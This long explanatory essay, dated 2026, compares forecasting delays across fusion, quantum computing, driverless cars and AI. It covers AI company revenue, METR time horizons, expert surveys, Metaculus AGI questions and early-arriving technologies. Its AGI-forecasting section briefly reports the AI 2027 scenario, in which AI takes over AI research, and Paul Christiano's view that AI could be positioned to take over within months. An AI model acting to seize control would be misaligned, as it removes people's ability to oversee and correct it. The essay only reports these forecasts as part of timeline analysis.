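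People who have to replace encryption can't wait for this uncertainty to be resolved. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* explains that planning the replacement depends on knowing how large a machine could break current systems. In October 2026 the American standards agency NIST confirmed that it will discourage the vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Gidney supported those dates in 2025. He did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he didn't want security to depend on progress being slow.

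Breaking a smaller target first could give some warning that RSA-2048 is at risk. Pappalardo and colleagues propose 512-bit Diffie–Hellman, an older system for agreeing on secret keys. Ordinary computers can already break it, so a quantum computer that did so would pose no new threat, but the calculation uses every building block of the RSA-2048 one. They estimate that it would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Each qubit would have to last about two months between bit flips, which is also far beyond anything measured so far.

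## Technologies that pay only past a threshold and technologies that pay at every step

Quantum computing is a threshold technology, meaning it has little practical value until its performance passes a fixed level. Nobody would pay for a quantum computer that could break only 512-bit Diffie–Hellman, since ordinary computers can already do that. An incremental technology has paying users at each level of performance. Lithium-ion batteries powered camcorders in the early 1990s, long before anyone could build a good electric car around them, and camcorder buyers paid for some of the improvements that cars later needed.

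Sales can shorten a timeline by funding the next improvement, so developers do not have to convince anyone that the final goal is near. Users also find faults that the developers' own tests miss. And outsiders can follow progress without trusting the developers, since customers usually stop buying a product that is not useful to them.

People who work on a threshold technology depend on funders such as governments and investors. Funders who will see nothing useful for decades will at least want a date by which the technology should work, and an honest date can cost a project funding, as it probably did for the American fusion programme in the 1980s. If funders prefer early dates, the surviving projects will tend to be those with optimistic forecasts, even if most scientists in the field are more cautious.

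### Fusion and quantum computers

A fusion plant earns nothing from electricity until it passes breakeven, then generates more electricity than it uses, and then does so cheaply enough to compete with other sources. The National Ignition Facility has passed only breakeven.

Some fusion companies already sell products other than power. SHINE Technologies, in Wisconsin, fires deuterium into a heavy-hydrogen gas and uses the resulting neutrons to inspect aircraft parts. The machine uses far more energy than the fusion reactions release, but the customers are paying for neutrons. These sales do little to advance fusion power, because most of the deuterium loses its energy in the gas before it can fuse. Even a much better neutron source of this type would be far from breakeven.

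Superconducting magnets are more relevant. If plasma pressure rises in proportion to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. Hospitals and physics laboratories also want strong magnets, so their spending helps improve a component that tokamaks need. But these customers won't find out how plasma behaves in a full-size reactor. Fusion companies are also among the largest buyers of the newest superconducting tape, which they pay for with investors' money.

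A quantum computer has to get its error rate below the error-correction threshold, as Willow did in 2024, and then beat ordinary computers at something worth paying for. Nobody knows how good a machine the second step requires. According to Scientific American, Shor's algorithm is the only one that scientists are sure would make a quantum computer much faster than an ordinary one, and its main use is codebreaking, which has few lawful customers. Simulating molecules and materials looks like the most promising alternative, but Ewin Tang, a quantum computer scientist at Berkeley, told the magazine that few concrete plans have a provable advantage. In 2024 Boston Consulting Group nevertheless projected that quantum computers would create $450 billion to $850 billion of value by 2040, though it conceded that its 2021 forecast had been too optimistic.

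Among quantum computing companies, IonQ took in about $43 million in 2024, Rigetti $11 million and D-Wave $9 million. IonQ's sales have since grown quickly, partly because it bought other companies. Many of the buyers are governments, universities and companies preparing for better machines. They probably wouldn't pay if they knew the machines would never improve, so their spending is more like support for development than payment for what the machines can do now.

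### AI revenue and investment

Most people who pay for AI would pass that test. A programmer who uses a coding assistant to finish today's work would keep paying even if next year's model were no better. AI is therefore a technology that pays at every step, and its sales are much larger than those of fusion or quantum computing.

In the table, OpenAI's quarterly results come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and Anthropic's from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The run rates come from Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The commitments come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue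 Jumps $10B To $81B*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Share of operating costs covered by sales | 48% | 97% |
| Annualised run rate (unaudited) | $50 billion, end of November | $81 billion, end of October |
| Spending commitments | about $750 billion by 2030, for computing | about $901 billion in total |

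A run rate extends recent revenue over a year, and there is no standard way to calculate it. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Reuters later reported $50 billion for the same month, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's measure combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, but the company declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation. OpenAI is a private company, so its figures reach the public through leaks. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November, has to publish accounts. The two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

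Still, the growth is clear on any measure. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and it reached $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Companies account for most of this. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that in September 2026 more than 11,900 customers were each bringing in at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500. Large companies have bought AI widely, but these figures don't show whether it has made them more profitable, since a company of that size can spend $100,000 on an experiment. Anthropic's five largest customers also provide about a quarter of its revenue.

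Investment has grown beyond what sales can pay for. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it in data centres, and planned far more for 2026. Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months from September total $70.7 billion, most of a year's revenue at its October run rate. Some of the investment is circular. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services.

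AI companies therefore still rely on investors to cover the costs that their customers don't. In the third quarter, customers covered less than half of OpenAI's operating costs and nearly all of Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. If so, it had used up about $10 billion of its investors' money, which is less than the US government spent on magnetic fusion between 1978 and 2000, adjusted for inflation.

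An incremental technology can still stall if the next step costs more than customers and investors will pay. Developers have increased the computation used to train leading models more than fourfold a year, while the best chips improve by about 35% a year, so spending on training has had to roughly triple each year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, much more slowly than in the second, but at that rate it would still multiply by 4.7 in a year. OpenAI's revenue run rate was flat from the end of September to the end of November. Neither company can keep tripling its spending for long, since a $10 billion training run would grow to $270 billion within three years.

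OpenAI's flat autumn revenue is also an example of users checking progress. Early testers publicly criticised its new model, GPT-6.2, and its revenue run rate ended November about 20% below the company's internal target. OpenAI had already cut its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Fusion investors have no comparable signal, because nobody outside a fusion company uses its reactor.

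Revenue is a noisy measure of progress, though, because it also depends on price cuts, rivals' products and advertising, which now brings OpenAI $3 billion a year. When customers switch to a rival's better model, OpenAI loses revenue even though the field has advanced.

### Whether a paying product leads to AGI

Steady sales make it less likely that AI research will run out of money before the next improvement. They don't show that the improvements lead to AGI, because each new version of a product can sell well even if the approach behind it never gets that far.

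Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models are on such a path. In 2023 he called them an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system that writes one word at a time will eventually go wrong because every word adds a chance of error. If each of 1,000 words had a 0.1% chance of ruining an answer, only 37% of answers would survive.

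Commercial success doesn't refute his argument. Piston-engined aircraft sold well for decades and kept getting faster, but propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Airliners became much faster only when they switched to jet engines, which came from a separate line of research.

But LeCun's more specific claims have held up poorly. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. The following year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this. His calculation about errors assumes that a model can't correct an earlier mistake, but models trained to reason step by step often do.

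The aircraft comparison is also less discouraging than it looks, because jets could use the airports and airlines that propeller aircraft had paid for. If language models fall short of AGI, revenue from them will still have paid for data centres and trained researchers that another approach can use. LeCun has founded a company to develop such an approach. But the date of AGI would then depend on an idea that nobody has yet shown to work, and a forecaster might reasonably predict the same remaining wait year after year.

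Another objection is that AI may be incremental as an assistant but a threshold technology as a replacement for people. Suppose a report takes someone ten hours to write and two hours to check. If an AI system gets 80% of reports right, and a person checks them all and rewrites the failures, the average report takes four hours of human work. Even at 50%, it takes seven. An unreliable assistant is therefore worth buying, but the person is still needed until errors are rare enough that the reports can go unchecked.

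METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has measured how much shorter tasks must be for models to complete them reliably. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against human time. In late 2025 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks of 27 minutes or less. METR calls these lengths the 50% and 80% time horizons. Both have grown a great deal since.

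The 50% horizon was nearly eleven times the 80% horizon, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. In March 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months. If the 80% horizon grows at the same pace, it will reach any given task length about two years after the 50% horizon does.

A success rate of 99% would take longer, and how much longer depends heavily on how failures occur. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 50% horizon would be 69 times its 99% horizon, a lag of about three and a half years. Extending METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a ratio of about 2,600 and a lag of six and a half years. Both lags would be shorter at the pace since 2024, when doublings have taken less than seven months, but longer for most jobs, because METR's tasks are tidier. On this evidence, a reliability threshold delays full automation by years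 rather than decades, provided the trend continues.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of that conclusion, because carmakers sold partial versions for years while the full version ran late.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | 2017 | 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 | missed |
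| Ford, 2016: driverless cars in large numbers for ride services | 2021 | missed; Ford shut down its main driverless venture in 2022 |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | missed; a small service opened in Austin in 2025, with staff in the cars |

Between December 2015 and April 2019, Musk's date moved from 2017 to 2020, a slip rate of about 0.9, although the two goals were slightly different. Brin's estimate of five years became eight, an average slip rate of about 0.4. This is generous to him, since the first public service covered only a small area. By February 2026 Google's former project, now called Waymo, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, but most people still couldn't take one where they lived.

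Partial products such as driver-assistance systems brought in money and driving data, but a taxi company saves no wages until it can remove the driver. Supervising a car takes as long as driving it, unlike checking a report, which takes less time than writing one. The driverless taxi was therefore a threshold technology, and Waymo relied on funding from Google's parent company, Alphabet, for more than a decade.

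Waymo got past the threshold partly by starting in Phoenix, which has wide roads and little rain, and moving to harder cities later. AI developers can do the same by first automating work in which mistakes do little harm or are easy to detect. This would bring partial automation sooner, but it wouldn't bring forward AGI if AGI is defined as covering most cognitive work, just as a service in Phoenix didn't put driverless cars everywhere. If a ten-year forecast of AGI slipped at the same average rate as Brin's, it would come true after 16 years.

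## Whether forecasts of AGI keep a constant distance

People have been forecasting when AGI will arrive, under various names, since the 1950s. Several sets of these forecasts go back far enough to calculate a slip rate. Most of the predicted dates have moved earlier since 2016, but in one well-known forecast AGI stayed about two years away for three years.

### Predictions collected in 2012

Much of the support for the idea that AI is always about twenty years away comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper uses a database of 257 statements about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of these predictions as expert. Of those, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the other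 33. The rest were widely scattered, and experts' dates were often fifty years apart.

A cluster at 16 to 25 years implies a slip rate near 1 only if it appears in predictions from every decade. Armstrong and Sotala's evidence for this is a similar pattern of waits in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most made before the late 1980s. But a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a wait of less than 42 years. The group therefore excludes any predictions from that period with dates after 2012.

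The division into experts and others is the result of the paper's spreadsheet error. The misread column recorded how each forecaster justified the date, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appear on both sides. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Katja Grace of AI Impacts could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data. Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the predictions by the forecasters' backgrounds, for AI Impacts:

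| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the cluster seems to come mainly from people who had chosen to work on AGI or write about the future. Most of the computer scientists whom Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. That whole survey counts as one prediction in the database.

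### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys also collect dates from people who would never have volunteered one. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has asked about a more demanding milestone since 2016. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

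The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Its figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The last column shows the answers to a separate question about when machines could do every occupation.

| Survey | Even chance of machines better at every task | Horizon | Slip rate since the previous survey | Even chance of every occupation automatable |
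|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years | −0.3 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | −10 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | −4 | 2098 |

(*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 2060 for the 2022 survey, but AI Impacts reported a wait of 37 years, which makes 2059.)

Over the eight years, the date for machines that are better at every task moved 19 years earlier, an average slip rate of about −2.4. The largest shift came in the fourteen months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also widened the survey in those months, from about 700 researchers at two conferences to 2,778 from six leading venues, so some of the shift may be due to the change in respondents.

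In the early 2010s, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is much easier than beating people at everything, which is the standard in this series. So although the forecast date moved from 2040–2050 in their result to 2061 in the 2016 survey, this needn't mean that anyone had become more pessimistic.

The forecast date for the question about occupations moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, a slip rate of more than 4, and then 66 years earlier by the end of 2024. So during the first six years, AGI was getting closer by one definition and receding by the other in the same surveys.

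The two answers are also hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, yet the 2024 respondents put the second event 56 years after the first. Different wording and definitions may explain some of the gap, but according to Portfolio, the survey's researchers don't know why it is so large. At least one of the dates must be badly wrong, which is a good reason to trust the direction of the answers more than the years.

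Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its invitees. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, and participants can change their predictions at any time. Its two long-running questions about AGI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), each have more than 1,800 forecasters.

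Most of the dates below come from saved copies of the site. The date for 2023 comes from the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The dates for the start of 2025 and January 2026 come from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on AI, and the date for March 2026 comes from Longterm Wiki.

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | Years away | General AI | Years away |
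|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 | | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2.0 | | |
| Start of 2025 | | | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 | July 2032 | 6.9 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| January 2026 | | | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| March 2026 | | | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 | October 2032 | 6.2 |
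| October 2026 | September 2027 | 0.9 | November 2030 | 4.0 |

From July 2023 to July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI receded as fusion does in the joke. It moved about 2.6 years later in three years, a slip rate of nearly 0.9, and in the last of those years the rate was about 1.3. The date then moved almost a year earlier in three months.

The measured slip rate depends heavily on the starting point. In early 2020 the forecast date for weakly general AI was about 2051, and by July 2023 it had moved 25 years earlier. Measuring from July 2023 gives a slip rate of 0.5, but weakly general AI has approached very quickly if the measurement starts in 2020.

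The resolution rules probably explain part of the drift after 2023. To count as weakly general, a single unified system has to pass a set of tests, one of which involves the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. A trader on Manifold, another forecasting site, cited the single-system and Montezuma's Revenge requirements as the reason for betting against weak AGI in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* A company can make its assistant far better at paid work without training it to play an old video game, and it has little reason to enter one system for all the tests, so the forecast is partly about when someone will choose to do so.

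Under those conditions, a constant wait needn't be a mistake. If the median wait is two years and the chance of success is the same every year, three years will pass without success about 35% of the time. But the rules were the same in July and October 2026, so they can't explain why the date suddenly moved earlier. Either the forecasters must have changed their minds about AI, or the group of forecasters must have changed.

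Some of the forecasts also look out of date. The October 2026 copy of the Metaculus forecast puts a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Either some forecasters had not updated their answers, or they thought an existing system already qualified.

The question about general AI has requirements that are harder to meet. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus rules, the system must get through a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must also pass tests of robotics, academic knowledge and programming, according to Longterm Wiki. The robotics test could delay the date until years after AI can do most office work, so the question isn't a good guide to when AGI will arrive if AGI is defined by cognitive work alone.

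The forecast date for general AI moved more than two years later during 2025, then moved three years earlier by October 2026. Over the whole period it moved eight months earlier, a slip rate of about −0.4. However, a copy saved in February 2025 gives the starting forecast as April 2030 instead of July 2031, which makes the slip rate about +0.4. Since the two rates fall on either side of zero, the forecast was roughly on schedule.

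These movements are also small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In August 2025, the middle 50% of the forecast probability ran from November 2027 to December 2041, and every later median in the table falls well inside that range.

### AI 2027 and other forecasters

The best-known recent forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and then improves itself very quickly. One way to grade such a scenario is to divide the actual pace of AI progress by the pace it describes.

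This fraction converts directly into a slip rate. Suppose a milestone is due after H₀ years, and progress runs at a fraction f of the forecast pace. After t years, the work completed is what the forecaster expected to take only f × t years, so H₀ − ft years of work remain at the original pace. A forecaster who expects that pace from now on will give the date

t + H₀ − ft

which moves 1 − f years later for each year that passes. At 75% of the pace in AI 2027, the slip rate is 0.25. A milestone due 24 months after publication would then arrive after 32 months, in December 2027 instead of April. A forecaster who expected progress to stay at 75% would move the date to December immediately, and wouldn't need to move it again.

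A grade of 75% counts as an ordinary delay, not a receding timeline. But the grade may not hold, because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. An early grade mostly measures the period before the speed-up and gives little evidence about whether the speed-up will happen.

The year in the title was also earlier than the writers' best guess. According to 80,000 Hours, when the scenario came out, the writers expected an AI that could program better than any person to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in their story. Counting that difference as slippage would make their forecasting look worse than it was.

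*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks people who have published at least two dated forecasts with ranges. It compares their dates for AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

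A change of panel can't explain these movements, but people who publish several AGI forecasts tend to be those who find AGI plausible.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

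Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also differ widely. At the start of 2025, the Metaculus forecast was 2031 for general AI, defined as passing a fixed set of tests. The researchers AI Impacts had surveyed a month earlier gave 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. This 11-year gap is more than three times as large as any change in the Metaculus forecast since then. The definitions probably explain some of it, because the tests should be easier to pass. The two groups may also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

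Even sceptics have shortened their forecasts. 80,000 Hours cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun used to think AI that could replace a human worker was decades away, and now think it is about ten years away.

### The swings of 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, forecasts moved earlier because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. Many people hoped that training on problems with checkable answers would also make models better at messier work, because earlier training in following instructions had carried over surprisingly well.

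By late 2025 this hope had faded. According to 80,000 Hours, the new models were still bad at tasks like booking a flight or organising an event. More than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from more thinking time. This gain looked hard to repeat, because going from almost no thinking time to a minute is feasible, but there aren't enough chips in the world to give every question a hundred minutes.

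The training itself also took a lot of computing. A reasoning model may write hundreds of pages in an attempt at one problem and then learn only whether its answer was right. The researcher Toby Ord estimated that a model might learn a millionth as much per unit of computing this way as it does from the older method of predicting the next word. The AI Futures Project also found that its first forecasting model had neglected how much harder improvements become to find, and correcting this delayed its forecast dates by one to two years.

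Opinion reversed again within weeks. In early February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day that were much better at long programming tasks, and both companies said their models had helped to build themselves. Some of the pessimistic arguments also turned out to be weaker than they had seemed. Ord's estimate rested on little data, and the research organisation Epoch AI pointed out that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

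80,000 Hours thought opinion had probably overshot both times and that nobody knew whether the underlying progress had sped up. AI may have become useful enough for many more people to adopt it, which can look like acceleration even when the technology improves steadily.

Forecasters moved their dates earlier again after a report by METR in the autumn of 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes new forecasts by the AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought that AI could be in a position to take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz disagreed with the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that can fully automate AI research, and put the chance of it in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but that many should have done so months before.

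If he is right, these forecasters respond too slowly to news, as Nordhaus found economists did. FutureSearch's writer admits to something similar, saying he feels he knows which way he will revise his forecast next.

### Why a shrinking horizon isn't proof

A forecast date that nobody revises gets a year closer every year, even if it is wrong. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast horizon shrank by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. The passage of time accounts for eight of those years, and earlier forecast dates account for the other 19.

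Researchers' answer moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024, so they were wrong at least once. If either date is about right, the other is off by nearly two decades. All three revisions were toward earlier dates, which suggests that researchers update slowly and may give an even earlier date next time. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

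Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read the same reports and each other's forecasts. When a dozen people shorten their timelines in the month after a new model comes out, they are mostly responding to one piece of evidence.

Shorter forecasts that have already come due are a better test. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI beat most forecasts made over the previous 18 months. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen. Their average slip rate was therefore between 0 and 0.67, which is an ordinary delay. Todd had published one of the forecasts that proved too slow, so he was also assessing his own work. Forecasters who were too cautious about next year's models may also be too cautious about AGI,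 but only if AGI needs more of the same kind of progress.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", meaning hard work and money, and insight. People can predict how long grind will take reasonably well, but not when an insight will come. Researchers disagree about which of the two AGI needs. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must have held both views, which means they were predicting the timing of a discovery that nobody had made. The poll is too small to represent the field, but those forecasts should have especially wide ranges.

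The forecast distance to AGI could also start growing again. 80,000 Hours expects 2028 to 2032 to be unusually important, because until then AI companies can grow by taking chips, electricity and engineers from other industries. By 2032, at present rates, AI would use a large share of all three, and the next model might cost a trillion dollars to train. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress will probably slow, and forecasters who had counted on the earlier pace would have to push their dates back several years at once.

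## Technologies that arrived earlier than forecast

Forecasters can also be too pessimistic. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and in 1903 they both flew. If errors like his are common, we can't infer much about other technologies from fusion's record of delays.

### Flight, fission, the genome and Covid-19 vaccines

Technologies that arrive early have average slip rates below zero.

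| Forecast | Implied arrival date | What happened | Average slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: no flight for 50 years | 1951 | first powered flight, 1903 | about −24 |
| Human Genome Project, 1990: a full sequence in 15 years | 2005 | declared complete in 2003, with about 8% missing | −0.2 |
| Anthony Fauci, March 2020: a Covid-19 vaccine in 12 to 18 months | March to September 2021 | first authorisation after a large trial, December 2020 | −0.3 to −1 |

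The slip rate exaggerates early arrivals. A project that takes twice as long as forecast has an average slip rate of 0.5, and one that takes half as long has a rate of −1, though both forecasts were wrong by a factor of two. Wright's forecast was wrong by a factor of 25, and the British physicists who said in 1958 that fusion was ten years from break-even were wrong by a factor of about six.

Wilbur Wright's forecast that flight was fifty years away is known only from his own admission in a 1908 speech, which Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* reproduces. In May 1900 he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he believed flight was "possible to man". His later pessimism probably came from the summer of 1901, when the brothers' new glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 small wings. On 17 December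 1903 the best of their four flights lasted 59 seconds, and by October 1905 they could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford has a worse reputation than he deserves. In the version of his September 1933 speech that Badash (1986) quotes, he was talking about using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right about that, since nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938, and he gave no date that could turn out wrong. People often repeat that he called atomic energy "moonshine", a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that would release it. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported the speech as a flat dismissal, and so did Szilard in his recollections, *England 1933*.

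The Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out that Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before the discovery of fission, so he knew of no element that would sustain one. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013) makes the path look too easy when it says that his idea worked the first time anyone tried it, in the first reactor on 2 December 1942.

Forecasts of a nuclear chain reaction made in 1939 are a better test, because physicists knew by then that uranium splits. Leo Szilard later recalled that Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Less than four years later, Fermi's own team ran the first reactor. Events with a 10% chance do happen, and this result favours a forecast of 50% over Fermi's by only five to one.

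The Human Genome Project finished early by its own definition of completion. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome in three years, and the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003. It met the new target, but other researchers did not fill the last large gaps until 2022. If the goal was to sequence every letter of the genome, it took 32 years instead of 15, a slip rate of about 0.5.

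The Covid-19 vaccines arrived three to nine months earlier than Fauci forecast, and they beat the previous record for vaccine development, about four years for mumps, by much more. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Researchers had also studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to target.

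### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, repeatedly underestimated solar power. In its outlooks from 2002 to 2010, it projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015. The world added 50 GW that year, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article on Greenpeace's site Unearthed.

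Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes researcher Auke Hoekstra's well-known chart of the error. In each edition, the agency raised its starting point to match the latest yearly installations, then projected that they would stay at about that level.

This produces the opposite of a receding timeline. Suppose the world has 100 GW of solar panels and adds 20 GW a year. A forecaster who expects additions to stay at 20 GW will predict 500 GW in 20 years. If the world adds 30 GW in the first year, and she then expects 30 GW every year, the remaining wait falls to about 12 years. Her date has moved almost seven years earlier in one year, and it will keep moving earlier as long as additions grow.

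The agency's scenario in Hoekstra's chart was a conditional forecast. It assumed only the policies governments had already announced, and governments kept adding subsidies. Private analysts could guess at future policy, but their forecasts were also too low. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, and the industry was soon installing about 135 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. BloombergNEF forecast in 2019 that installations in 2021 would be 124 to 157 GW, and later raised that range to 160 to 209 GW.

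Falling prices help explain the error. Each doubling of cumulative production of solar modules has cut their price by roughly a fifth, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. A forecaster who assumes flat installations will also expect prices to fall slowly, and the high prices then seem to justify the assumption. The agency did much better with quantities that change slowly. A study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

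### Board games and AI benchmarks

The best-known early arrival in AI is computer Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Computer chess, by contrast, took longer than forecast. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took 39.

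Recent forecasts mostly concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. In a 2021 prize contest, forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four of them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. It reached 50.3% in June 2022, so almost all the progress they expected in four years came in one. That result appeared on the forecast's target date, and the forecasters would have looked much better if it had appeared a day later. Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned the forecasts, admitted in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he and other experts had also underestimated progress.

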